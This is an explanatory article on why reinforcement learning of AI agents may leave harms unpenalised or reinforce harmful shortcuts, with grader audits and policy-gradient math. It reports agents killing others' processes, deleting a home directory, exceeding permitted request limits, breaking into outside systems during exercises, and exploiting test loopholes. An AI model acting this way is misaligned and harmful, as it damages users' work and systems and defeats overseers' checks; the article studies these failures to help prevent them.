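# Harms that reward ignores and harmful shortcuts that reward reinforces in the training of AI agents

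## Two ways a harm can go unpenalised

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by running commands, editing files and calling other software, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers usually build one in stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing and code. Fine-tuning on examples then teaches it to follow instructions and, to some extent, to behave well. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

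The score in that last stage mostly reflects whether the agent finished the task. Agents also do damage along the way, and much of it doesn't affect the score. Only some of this unpenalised damage is likely to become more common as training goes on.

### Training on outcomes

Agents are trained in episodes, each of which is one attempt at one task, from the first action to the point where a grader scores the result. The grader (or verifier) can be another model, but for coding agents it is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of the software's behaviour. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the reward for repairing software is binary and depends on whether the final patch passes every test. According to Shen (2026) in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, developers like to score finished work because the signal is direct and scales to many kinds of task.

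The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The model draws its actions at random from those probabilities, so two attempts at the same task come out differently. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents as fast becoming the standard method for agents, samples a group of complete attempts at one task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If three of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 3/8. The update then raises the probability of the actions in the three passes and lowers the probability of the actions in the five failures. Researchers call the difference between an attempt's reward and the average the advantage, and they call methods that work this way policy-gradient methods. If all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero, so the reward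 doesn't change the probability of any action, even if two of the attempts wrecked something on the way.

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's reward arrives only when the attempt is over, possibly after dozens of actions, and the whole attempt shares one number. Useful steps, recurring mistakes and "incidental choices" therefore all receive the same signal, which is the central problem in *Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An update that reinforces a passing attempt also reinforces any pointless or harmful steps in it. But a step that has no effect on success is equally common in failed and successful attempts, so over many attempts the updates that reinforce it and the updates that discourage it roughly cancel.

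The usual training objective also subtracts a penalty when the policy moves away from a reference model. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), this keeps the policy from straying too far from what it learned in pretraining and fine-tuning. Where a behaviour does not affect the reward, the penalty favours the behaviour the model already had.

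### A busy port and a shared folder

Suppose an agent must start a web server so that a project's tests pass. The tests reach the server through a port, a numbered channel on the machine that normally only one program can listen on at a time. When the agent tries to start the server, it finds that a process it does not recognise is already using the port. The process could be left over from the agent's own earlier attempt, or a colleague's job that has been running since yesterday.

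The agent can kill the process and take the port. It can configure the server to use another port, which also requires finding every setting that refers to the old one. Or it can leave everything alone, fail to start the server, and lose the reward. Users of coding agents run into the first option. In a bug report titled *Cursor occupying ports and not freeing up*, a user of the code editor Cursor complains that its agent sometimes kills their own development server and starts a new one.

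In an invented example, attempts that kill the process pass nine times in ten, attempts that move to another port pass six times in ten because some forgotten file still points to the old port, and attempts that stop never pass. In any group of attempts, those that kill the process will score above the average more often than the others, so the update makes killing more probable and the next group contains more of it. Neither the reward nor the update depends on whose process it was.

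Now suppose the server is up and the tests already pass. The agent then cleans up by clearing a shared temporary folder that holds someone else's files as well as its own. The grader runs the tests against the server but doesn't check the folder, so the grade is the same whether the agent deleted only its own files, everything, or nothing. Clean-up does go wrong in practice. Docker, a company that makes tools for packaging software, recounts a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had mistakenly created a directory named with a tilde. On the command line, a bare tilde stands for the user's home directory, so when the agent later tried to remove the stray directory, it deleted the user's home directory.

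The folder is an ignored harm, one that does not change the expected reward (the average over many attempts). Killing the process is a rewarded shortcut, a harmful action that raises the expected reward, usually because it makes completion more likely or easier. The two differ in their reward gap, which is the expected reward with the harmful action minus the expected reward with the harmless alternative. With the numbers above, the gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for killing the process rather than moving the port, and zero for the folder.

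These labels depend on the setting as well as the act. If every test reads the port number from one configuration file, moving the server works as reliably as killing the process, and killing it becomes an ignored harm. If the disk is full and the tests need space to write, clearing the shared folder starts to increase reward. If the unknown process happens to be the database the tests depend on, killing it makes the tests fail, and training discourages it without anyone having planned that. Classifying a harm therefore requires measuring the gap in the environment where training takes place.

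### Both cases in real graders

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) gives a clear example of an ignored harm. AppWorld is a benchmark of graded tasks in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. One task asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who still owe their share of a dinner. A correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker got two, and the run still passed the tests because they match each new request to an expected share by its receiver and don't count the requests. Papers on three reinforcement learning methods report training on 90 AppWorld tasks, the size of the released training set, which includes this task. All three methods compute reward from the tests alone, so a run with the duplicate would earn full reward. Abrich takes this to mean that such training would neither correct a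 policy that sends duplicates nor push a policy toward sending them.

The paper borrows two terms from program specification. The postcondition requires that the change the task asked for has been made, and the frame condition requires that everything else stays as it was. The AppWorld tests check the first well and the second patchily. The same is true of WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser. When its form check ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs that filled in a field nobody had asked for. Every wrongly accepted run that Abrich confirmed did the requested work but broke the frame condition. Abrich planted these errors by hand after reading the graders' code, and concedes that the contrast partly reflects where the search took place. The results do not show how often agents make such errors.

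Shen deliberately built tasks of the opposite kind, in which the agent can finish the job within the stated rules, but some way of breaking them brings more reward than any way of keeping them. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs with the help of an external service, and it can get more jobs done by making more requests than it has permission for. When Shen trained a small open model on task reward alone, it did more real work, but it also broke the limit far more often where the allowance was tight. The grader measured the work correctly, but the reward had no term for permission. The port example has the same structure, except that the shortcut there improves the chance of passing instead of increasing output. Since Shen chose tasks in which breaking the rules increases reward, the experiment is evidence about what training does with such shortcuts, but not about how many ordinary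 training environments contain them.

### The vase in the robot's path

The distinction is older than language-model agents, though its first well-known statement doesn't separate the two kinds of harm. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe five research problems about accidents in machine learning, including "avoiding negative side effects". Their example is a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward is only for moving the box, they argue, the robot will probably knock the vase over.

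The general argument has two steps. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" over all the others. An agent that optimises such a reward might then cause major disruption if this gives it "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand". The first step describes an ignored harm and the second a rewarded shortcut. The vase example needs both, because indifference alone gives a robot no reason to break anything. The robot breaks the vase because the vase is in its way and going round it takes time; elsewhere in the paper, the cleaning robot knocks over a vase "because it can clean faster by doing so". If the vase stood in a far corner, the reward would still not penalise breaking it, but the robot would have no incentive to do so, and whether the vase survived would depend on how carefully the robot happened to move.

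A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that nobody can list every disruption in advance. They also expected side effects to be bad on average, since a random disturbance moves the world away from a state that people may have arranged to their liking. They distinguished side effects from reward hacking, where the agent games the objective itself, as when a robot covers up a mess so that it no longer registers as one. By this distinction, killing the process that holds the port is a side effect, because the server really does run and pass the tests.

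A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a similar problem that an agent could be trained on, with a box in place of the vase. The agent walks a small grid toward a goal worth 50 points and loses one point per step. The box blocks the shortest route, and an agent taking that route pushes it into a corner, where it can't be moved back. A longer route leaves the box where it can still be moved back. The agent's reward does not depend on the box, but a second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 5 points for a box against a wall and 10 for one in a corner. The harmful route earns more reward only because the agent would lose a few points on the extra steps of the longer one. In the group of environments where the visible and hidden scores differ, the two standard learning algorithms tested did quite well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden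 score.

Agents like those on the grid start with almost no habits, so there was little point in asking what they would do where the reward neither encourages nor penalises their behaviour. A language model, however, starts reinforcement learning with many habits from human writing and fine-tuning. Its starting rate for a harm is how often it commits that harm before reinforcement learning begins. If the reward ignores the harm, the starting rate largely determines how often the model commits it after training.

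### Change without selection

An ignored harm undergoes the kind of change that biologists call genetic drift. Natural selection makes a gene variant more common if it helps its carriers to survive and reproduce. A variant that neither helps nor hurts also changes in frequency, but only through luck in which individuals leave offspring. The standard illustration is a jar of ten red and ten blue marbles. You draw a marble at random, put a new one of the same colour into a second jar, return the first, and repeat until the second jar holds 20. It may hold 12 red marbles, or 9. If you fill a third jar from the second in the same way, and so on, the mix changes at random until one colour has vanished. The process never favours red, so the expected share of red stays constant, and the chance that red eventually fills the jar equals its current share. The mix changes faster in smaller jars.

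Neutral drift in a trained agent is change in the rate of a harm that reward ignores, caused by chance in sampling and not by any difference in reward. A small batch of attempts may happen to include two successes in which the agent cleared the shared folder, and training on them makes clearing it slightly more likely. Another batch may make it less likely again. The rate can end a single training run some way from where it began, but across many runs the changes have no consistent direction.

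The main complication also has a parallel in genetics, where a neutral variant close to a helpful one on the same chromosome can spread along with it. The counterpart in training is carry-over, a change in one behaviour caused by rewards for a different one. If reinforcement learning teaches an agent that it may kill other people's processes when they block a port, the agent may also become more willing to delete other people's files. It would then delete the folder more often, although deleting it was never rewarded.

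### Two predictions about recklessness

An agent is reckless, in the sense used here, if it is willing to take harmful actions to complete an assigned task and has no aim beyond that task. The wording follows Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In September 2026 it assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The models were trying to finish the exercise, and Anthropic found no evidence that they pursued goals of their own.

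Both the port and the folder cases can be called reckless, and reports of reckless acts often don't make clear which of the two they resemble. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's testing) for Claude Mythos 5 describes agents that killed each other's processes after accidentally starting in the same working directory, where they shared files and limits on how often they could call outside services. Anthropic saw this in one instance while monitoring its own internal use of the model, so it is little evidence of whether training had ever rewarded the behaviour, although getting rid of a rival for scarce resources looks advantageous.

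If reckless acts are mostly ignored harms, their rate should stay near its level before reinforcement learning, apart from some drift, however long training lasts. The likely cause would then be in the pretraining data and the fine-tuning. If they are mostly rewarded shortcuts, the rate should rise with training, and rise fastest in environments where the shortcut earns the most reward. Reinforcement learning would then erode good habits from fine-tuning even as it made the agent more useful.

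Anthropic has reasoned this way about a related fault, biased reasoning, which is the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. In its September assessment, investigators found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise over training, and they took this as a sign that the environments do not directly encourage it. In the same document, the company commits to further work on finding and removing environments that do encourage misaligned behaviour, so it evidently believes it has both kinds of environment.

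Either prediction needs a rate of harm per opportunity. An agent that never gets its server running never reaches the clean-up. If training raises its success rate to nine in ten, it will clear the shared folder far more often per thousand episodes, even if it is no more likely to do so each time it cleans up.

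## How to tell whether a harm pays

To measure a harm's reward gap, a developer can write down what the agent must leave alone during the task, build pairs of runs that differ only in the harm, grade both runs in each pair, and check independently of the grader what each run changed.

### Measuring the gap

The frame condition is easier to write as a list of what may change than as a list of what may not. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) explains that a rubric written before the attempt can't list every way a task can go wrong, so catching an unrequested item in a shopping cart takes a separate pass over the run. For the dinner task in AppWorld, the permitted changes are one payment request for the right amount to each coworker who still owes money, plus the notifications those requests trigger. Any other difference between the start and the end breaks the frame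 condition, except in fields irrelevant to the task, such as record numbers and timestamps. In the port example, the list would cover the new server, its logs and the agent's edits to the project. Stopping a colleague's process then counts as a violation even if nobody thought to forbid it.

The two runs in a pair should do the same work, one with the harm and one without. The simplest way to get them is to take a run known to be correct and edit the harm in. Sorting ordinary runs by whether they contain the harm is less reliable, because an agent that gets further into a task also has more chances to break something. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) studies graders that give partial credit. It compares the scores of two runs only if a private program finds that both end with the same sub-goals met and the same ones credited to the agent. One grader it tested credits the furthest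 point a run reached, even if the agent later undid the work. On a scale from 0 to 1, that grader scored the manipulated runs 0.252 higher on average across 15 pairs. The matching covers only the task's own goals, so two matched runs could still do very different damage elsewhere. A test for side effects needs runs with equal progress that differ only in one chosen piece of outside damage.

If a finished run with the harm and one without it get the same grade, the grader doesn't score the harm itself. Expected reward can still differ greatly, because the harm may determine whether the agent finishes at all. In the port example, finished runs pass whether they killed the process on the port or moved the server. The gap of 0.3 came from attempts that moved the server and never got the tests to pass. When the harm comes midway through a run, the developer can measure the gap by saving the environment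 at the moment of choice, forcing the harmful action in one copy and the harmless one in another, and letting the policy continue from each many times. With 50 continuations of each, the standard error on a gap between 0.9 and 0.6 is about 0.08, so the gap is clear. A gap between 0.90 and 0.87 would need roughly 3,000 continuations of each to stand out as clearly. Training may include far more attempts than that, so finding no difference in a small sample is weak evidence that reward ignores the harm.

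The last step is to confirm that the harm took place. Much software ignores repeated requests, and if the edit to a run had no effect, a pass isn't evidence about the grader. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) studies agents that carry out the same action twice. Its checking program reads the final state and a ledger of every effect the software committed, and it counts duplicates, unrequested writes and damage to records outside the task. The ledger lets it count a duplicate even if the agent later reversed it. A language model reading the transcript is a poor substitute. Abrich cites a benchmark of such judges in which the one with the highest recall for side effects identified the mistake in only 24.1% of 232 affected runs.

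### An audit of two benchmarks

Abrich's audit of AppWorld and WorkArena is the most complete use of edited pairs on graders that researchers also train against. The method comes from mutation testing, in which engineers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. Abrich edited the benchmarks' reference solutions instead. Some edits left the work undone or wrong by dropping the last write, keeping only the first of several writes, changing a value, or reporting success without writing anything. Others added a change nobody had requested. Abrich counted a pass as a grader error only when a separate check of the application's data confirmed the wrong effect.

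The graders rejected nearly all runs with missing or incorrect work. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 such runs, and WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93. The nine that WorkArena's tests passed were harmless, because the form field that the edit left out already held the requested value by default. The graders also rejected all 118 runs that correctly completed a slightly different task, such as one with a different amount or recipient.

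AppWorld's tests missed some unrequested changes. Abrich repeated the final write in 48 tasks, three variants of each of 16 templates, and 39 of the edited runs passed. In 33 of those, the repeat added no counted write, so they don't show an error. The tests wrongly passed the other six, which were all three variants of the dinner task and of a task that adds songs to a queue. One extra assertion per template, requiring the right number of new records, rejected all six duplicates and still accepted all six correct runs.

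In WorkArena, the extra change was a value in a form field that the task never mentioned. The grader checks the requested fields directly, but relies on a script in the web page to flag changes to other fields. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag before the grader checks it. In all 36 edited forms that passed the single check after submission, the saved record contained the extra value. These came from 84 planned pairs. Of the rest, 27 failed a configuration check and 21 had a hidden, read-only or disabled input, so the result covers 12 fields on two types of form.

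The duplicate earns the same reward as the correct run, so Abrich concludes that training on that reward would neither correct the duplicate nor push towards it. The usual audits also miss the problem, because they add an exploit to a run and look for a change in score, and the duplicate doesn't change the score. Isolating the grader so that agents can't tamper with it doesn't help either, because the duplicate never touches the grader. The evidence of the duplicate is in the saved application data.

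AppWorld's published baseline runs from 2024 give some evidence on whether agents produce the duplicate unprompted. Of the 249 runs that created a payment request, 29 repeated the call with identical contents, and in six of those the database ended up with two identical new requests. None of the 89 passing runs repeated the call. This doesn't establish that the duplicate lowers reward, because in 20 of the 29 the tests failed on other grounds, and an agent that is already failing may well be more likely to repeat its calls. In the edited runs, which differ only in the duplicate, it did not lower reward on the dinner template.

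The audit's baseline runs come from the benchmark's test tasks, so they give no duplicate rate for the affected training tasks. Repeating the last call was the only unrequested change Abrich planted in AppWorld. He also trained no policy. He proposes training one policy on the original tests and another on the repaired ones, then counting duplicates in both, but nobody has yet run that experiment.

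### Better than what?

The reward for a harm can be compared with two natural baselines. Comparing it with the reward for the best harmless strategy shows whether a perfectly trained policy would still commit the harm. Comparing it with the policy's current average reward shows whether the next update will make the harm more likely, since the update raises the probability of whatever scores above that average.

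Shen, whose tasks have a guaranteed reward gap, uses the stricter comparison, counting a violation as profitable only if it earns more than every strategy that keeps the rules. Shen notes that violations that fail this test can still raise a policy's score.

Suppose the best clean way of doing a task scores 1.0, but the model rarely finds it, and its clean attempts average only 0.3. A harmful shortcut scores 0.6. A perfect agent would score lower by taking the shortcut. But if the model takes it in one attempt in ten, the model's overall average is 0.33, well below the shortcut's 0.6. The table also assumes that the model finds the best clean way in 1% of attempts.

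| Way of doing the task | Share of attempts | Reward | Advantage | Share × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best clean way | 1% | 1.00 | +0.67 | +0.007 |
| Other clean attempts | 89% | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.034 |
| Harmful shortcut | 10% | 0.60 | +0.27 | +0.027 |

*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) derives a result for the simplest kind of policy gradient that explains why the last column matters. A policy computes each action's probability from a number called a logit, which rises or falls at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. The best clean way has the largest advantage, but the model tries it so seldom that the shortcut's logit grows four times as fast. In groups of eight attempts, the best clean way would appear in about one group in thirteen. In the other groups, only lucky clean attempts could give the update anything better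 than the shortcut to reinforce.

The shortcut's advantage turns negative once the policy's average reward passes 0.6, but reaching that average can take a long time. Mei and Osband give an example with three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that starts by choosing them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. The policy first moves towards the action worth 0.9, because the worst action keeps the average below 0.9. It then takes over 7,000 iterations to move away from that action. In theory it eventually reaches the best action, but that guarantee assumes exact gradients and unlimited time, which real training doesn't have.

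The choice of comparison matters even when the shortcut earns no more than successful honest work. In the coding tasks of *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a program that exploits a loophole in the tests gets the same reward as a correct one, so the exploit has no advantage over the best honest strategy. Yet training can raise the exploit's share to more than half of all attempts, because many honest attempts fail. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar shift after GRPO training on 320 sampled responses. The share of responses that passed the tests rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The model had learned to exploit the tests in earlier fine-tuning and did so in 56.2% of responses at the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that start out honest.

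The policy's current average reward is the right comparison for predicting what training will do next, and the developer has to measure it again as the policy improves. Comparing the harm's reward with that of the best harmless strategy shows whether the harm would still earn more reward once the agent had become good at the task.

### Harms that only look ignored

Training can favour a harm even when the grader's score does not depend on it. One common reason is that avoiding the harm takes work. Before clearing the shared folder, a careful agent lists the files, finds out who owns them and may check when they were last used. Many reinforcement learning methods discount later rewards, multiplying the reward by a factor slightly below one for each step that passes before it arrives. With a factor of 0.99, five extra steps shrink a reward of 0.90 to 0.90 × 0.99⁵, or about 0.856. The careless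 agent's reward is therefore about 0.044 higher, even though the tests don't examine the folder. The careful agent would break even only if its checks prevented enough mistakes that the tests do catch to raise its expected reward before discounting from 0.90 to about 0.946. Methods that score whole attempts without a discount can produce the same pressure through limits on steps or transcript length, because a careful agent reaches those limits more often.

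Checking can prevent harm. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), agents could not tell from some errors whether an action had gone through. Agents that retried without checking caused duplicates in 32%, 52% and 76% of runs as faults grew more severe. When a wrapper first checked whether the action had already happened, the figures fell to 0%, 16% and 20%. Agents do not always choose well when they can make only a few checks. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents could verify only some of the notes they had inherited. With one check, they picked the note that mattered in 5.3% of episodes, compared with about 17% for a random choice among six. With four checks, they picked it in 88.7%, better than chance. If an environment limits checks, agents may therefore drop the useful ones first.

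Better tools can let an agent avoid harm without an extra step. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* also describes scripted agents that attach the same key to a request and to every retry, so that the service can recognise a repeat. These agents never cause a duplicate, and they don't have to check for one first.

A harm also raises reward when it frees a resource the task needs. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of this. The world has several attributes, and a person values more of each. A machine optimises a proxy, a stand-in objective that depends on only some of them. All the attributes draw on one limited resource, so past a certain point raising one means lowering another. The paper's first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise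 the machine could lower that attribute further, use the freed resource to raise one in the proxy, and score higher.

One example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, the optimum gives those two about 7.07 each and the others nothing. The proxy score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the person's total falls from 20 to 14.1.

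The loss there is limited because the attributes cannot fall below zero. A second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. If this holds and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any such proxy eventually takes utility below any given level. The condition holds, for example, when utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, the marginal cost of every attribute stays above some positive minimum, and the utility each attribute adds per unit of budget keeps falling towards zero as the attribute grows.

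Ordinary agent tasks rarely meet these assumptions in full. The model puts everything the person values on one budget and lets the optimisation run to its limit, and a trained policy is usually far from that limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly lists the paper among proposals to limit how hard a system optimises. Following the model, it is still useful to ask what any harm frees up. Deleting other people's files frees disk space, which matters only when the disk is nearly full. Stopping a colleague's job may free memory or processor time as well as a port. Sending a second payment request to the same coworker frees nothing.

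Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an efficient machine as one that wastes no resources, so it lowers an attribute the proxy omits only to raise one the proxy includes. Its only harms are therefore rewarded shortcuts, not ignored harms. They also show that if the machine must hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy also raises the person's utility. This requirement is the frame condition again, and they concede that it is hard to enforce when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

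The same act can earn reward in one environment and not in another. In AppWorld, repeating the last write changed no record counts in 11 of the 16 templates. In the other five it added records, and the tests rejected the repeat in three and accepted it in two. In WorkArena, the outcome can depend on the order in which fields are filled. When Abrich had the grader run after every field, as the benchmark's framework can, filling the extra field first always earned zero reward. Filling it last still earned full reward in all eight cases where it was a text field or a link to another record. He thinks this is because the page registers a change in such a field only when the cursor leaves it, which for the last field happens at the click on submit.

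Labeling a whole type of harm as ignored or rewarded is therefore unreliable. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), which studies agents that make phone calls, describes rules about when to call and identifying oneself first as neutral to the outcome. It also says that breaking such rules often increases apparent success, because shortcuts speed things up. Both can be true of different calls, but training treats the two cases differently. The paper's experiment with destructive shell commands doesn't settle whether those commands help agents succeed. A small model succeeded in about 10% of tasks when trained with a penalty on the commands and about 12% when trained without it. The penalty seems to have reduced success only slightly, but with so few successes, a modest benefit from the commands could easily go unnoticed.

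Training that reinforces retries can also produce more duplicate payments, even when the reward ignores duplicates. Suppose half of the payment requests that time out have in fact gone through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* found that agents cannot tell from the response whether a request went through, so a policy that doesn't investigate must treat both cases alike. Under the dinner task's tests, an agent that always resends the request passes every time, and one that gives up passes half the time. Resending therefore averages 0.5 more reward than giving up, and training will reinforce it if the policy often gives up. Duplicates will then become more common, although they add no reward themselves. Abrich's conclusion still holds for two finished runs that differ only in the duplicate, but the policy chooses whether to retry before it knows whether the first request went through. If the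 tests counted requests, an agent that always resent would pass only half the time, and one that first checked whether the payment had gone through would pass every time.

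## What the training update does in each case

The reward gap shows which of two routes through a task earns more reward, but how far training shifts the policy towards that route also depends on how often the model takes it at the start and on the kind of update. For example, before training, a model might take a harmful route in 5% of attempts, a clean route in 45%, and a failing route that earns no reward in the other 50%. If the reward ignores the harm, the harmful and clean routes both have an expected reward of 0.9. If the harm is a rewarded shortcut, the expected reward is 0.9 for the harmful route and 0.5 for the clean one.

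Treating a whole attempt as one choice among a few routes is a simplification. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) defend it in *Rate or Fate?*, partly by arguing that a model's many different responses usually fall into a few recurring approaches.

### The plain gradient

Let p(a) be the probability of route a, Q(a) its expected reward, and V the policy's average reward, which is the sum of p(a)Q(a) over all routes. The softmax function turns the policy's logits θ(a) into probabilities:

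p(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ(b)

A small rise in θ(a) raises p(a) by p(a)(1 − p(a)) times the rise, and lowers every other p(b) by p(a)p(b) times the rise. The combined effect on V is p(a)(Q(a) − V). Gradient training moves each logit in proportion to its effect on V, which gives the rule stated earlier:

dθ(a)/dt = p(a) × (Q(a) − V)

where t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. The factor p(a) is there because the model learns about a route only when it takes it. To compare the harmful route h with the clean route c, take the logarithm of p(h)/p(c), called here the log-odds of the harm. It equals θ(h) − θ(c), so

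d/dt ln[p(h)/p(c)] = p(h)(Q(h) − V) − p(c)(Q(c) − V)

For the rewarded shortcut, V starts at 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.27. The harmful route's logit rises at 0.05 × 0.63 = 0.03 and the clean route's at 0.45 × 0.23 = 0.10. The shortcut becomes less likely relative to the clean route, even though its reward is 0.4 higher, because the model takes the clean route nine times as often.

The clean route's advantage shrinks to nothing as the route spreads and V climbs towards 0.5. In the equation, the odds of harmful against clean fall from 1:9 to about 1:15 at t = 15, when about 10% of attempts still fail. The odds return to 1:9 around t = 36 and reach 1:1 around t = 56, after which the shortcut becomes dominant. A developer who measured harm per successful attempt only early in training would see it fall, and might conclude that the reward discourages it.

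Small differences in the starting shares can greatly change how long training takes. In the earlier three-action example, escaping the second-best action took over 7,000 iterations. When Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) swapped the starting shares of the two better actions in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, the policy was close to the best one after 100 iterations.

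The ignored harm also ends up rarer under the plain gradient. Both successful routes have an advantage of 0.45 at the start, but the clean one again receives nine times the reinforcement. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that if θ is a route's logit, the difference in exp(−θ) between two routes with equal reward never changes. If each logit starts as the logarithm of its route's share, exp(−θ) is 1/0.05 = 20 for the harmful route and 1/0.45 ≈ 2.2 for the clean one, so the two values stay 17.8 apart. The clean route's value can shrink towards zero, which lets its probability grow, but the harmful route's value can never fall below 17.8, so its logit barely rises. The harmful route's share of all attempts peaks at 5.1%, then drops to 3.5% when 10% of attempts still fail and to 1.2% when 1% do.

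This doesn't make ignored harms safe, because the plain gradient strengthens whichever successful habit is more common. If the two starting shares were swapped, the harmful route would account for about 98% of attempts by the time only 1% fail. An agent that usually clears the whole shared folder, and only sometimes picks out its own files, would end up clearing everything almost every time, even though this earns no extra reward. The result also depends on how finely one divides the routes. If the clean 45% were split into nine variants at 5% each, with a separate logit for each, the harmful route would be as common as any of them and would remain a tenth of the successes.

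### The natural gradient

The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not by how much it changes the logits. For a table of routes this cancels the factor p(a), and the logits move at the rate Q(a) − V. The probabilities then follow

dp(a)/dt = p(a) × (Q(a) − V)

which is the replicator equation, the standard model of natural selection: a type grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the population's average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the corresponding update for logits that a neural network computes. The log-odds now obey a much simpler rule:

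d/dt ln[p(h)/p(c)] = Q(h) − Q(c)

The right-hand side is the reward gap. For an ignored harm it is zero, so the odds stay at 1:9 throughout training. The harmful share of all attempts still nearly doubles, from 5% to almost 10%, because successful attempts replace failing ones. For the rewarded shortcut, the log-odds rise at a constant 0.4 per unit of time. Starting from 1:9, the shortcut reaches even odds after ln 9 / 0.4, or about 5.5 units. This is not strictly comparable with the plain gradient's 56 units, because a natural-gradient step moves the logits further.

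Researchers disagree about which rule GRPO follows. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model it with the replicator equation and conclude that equally correct answers keep their relative shares, apart from chance. In their model, STaR, which trains a model on its own successful reasoning, turns any early lead into dominance. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, evens out the shares of the preferred ones, so a rare ignored harm among them would become more common even with no reward difference. Rad and colleagues keep the extra factor of probability in their equation for GRPO and predict that the most common correct approach wins. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, reach the same conclusion. When they used GRPO to train a softmax policy over a short list of outputs, three of them correct,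 the correct output that started ahead steadily widened its lead.

That experiment used a list of outputs with separate logits, where the plain gradient should hold, so it is weak evidence about language models. Barzdukas and colleagues offer more relevant evidence. They fine-tuned a small language model to imitate three policies for quiz questions labelled with a year. Each policy answers questions up to its own cutoff year and refuses later ones. The policies with cutoffs of 2024, 2025 and 2026 supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning examples.

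Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 then rewarded the 2025 and 2026 cutoffs equally. If their odds had stayed at 3:1, the 2025 policy could have reached at most 75%. It reached 81%, which is in the direction expected from the plain gradient, but the excess is small and fine-tuning had only roughly reproduced the intended mix. A second round, on questions labelled 2026, rewarded only the 2026 policy, which rose to 96%. A behaviour that starts as a small minority can persist through a round of training that gives it no advantage and become dominant in the next.

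### A price on leaving the starting policy

The penalty for moving away from the starting policy p₀ usually measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln[p(a)/p₀(a)] over the routes the new policy takes. With the penalty, the policy maximises

Σ p(a)Q(a) − β Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/p₀(a)]

where β sets the price of distance. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one route to another can't raise this total, so Q(a) − β ln[p(a)/p₀(a)] must have the same value for every route. Solving for p(a) gives

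p*(a) ∝ p₀(a) × exp(Q(a)/β)

and for the log-odds

ln[p*(h)/p*(c)] = ln[p₀(h)/p₀(c)] + (Q(h) − Q(c))/β

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the KL-penalised update as Bayes' rule. The starting policy is the prior, and exp(Q/β) is the weight of the evidence that the reward supplies. The reward supplies no evidence about a harm it ignores, so the prior odds don't change. The paper contrasts this with reward maximisation without a penalty, which puts all probability on the highest-scoring outputs and doesn't determine how to divide it among ties.

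With β = 0.1, when reward ignores the harm, the harmful route ends with weight 0.05 × e⁹ ≈ 405, compared with 0.45 × e⁹ ≈ 3,646 for the clean route and 0.5 for the failing one, so the harm occurs in 10% of attempts. When reward favors the harmful shortcut, the clean route's weight is only 0.45 × e⁵ ≈ 67, and the harmful route's share is 405/472, or 86%. The reward gap between the two routes multiplies the starting odds of harmful to clean by e⁴, about 55.

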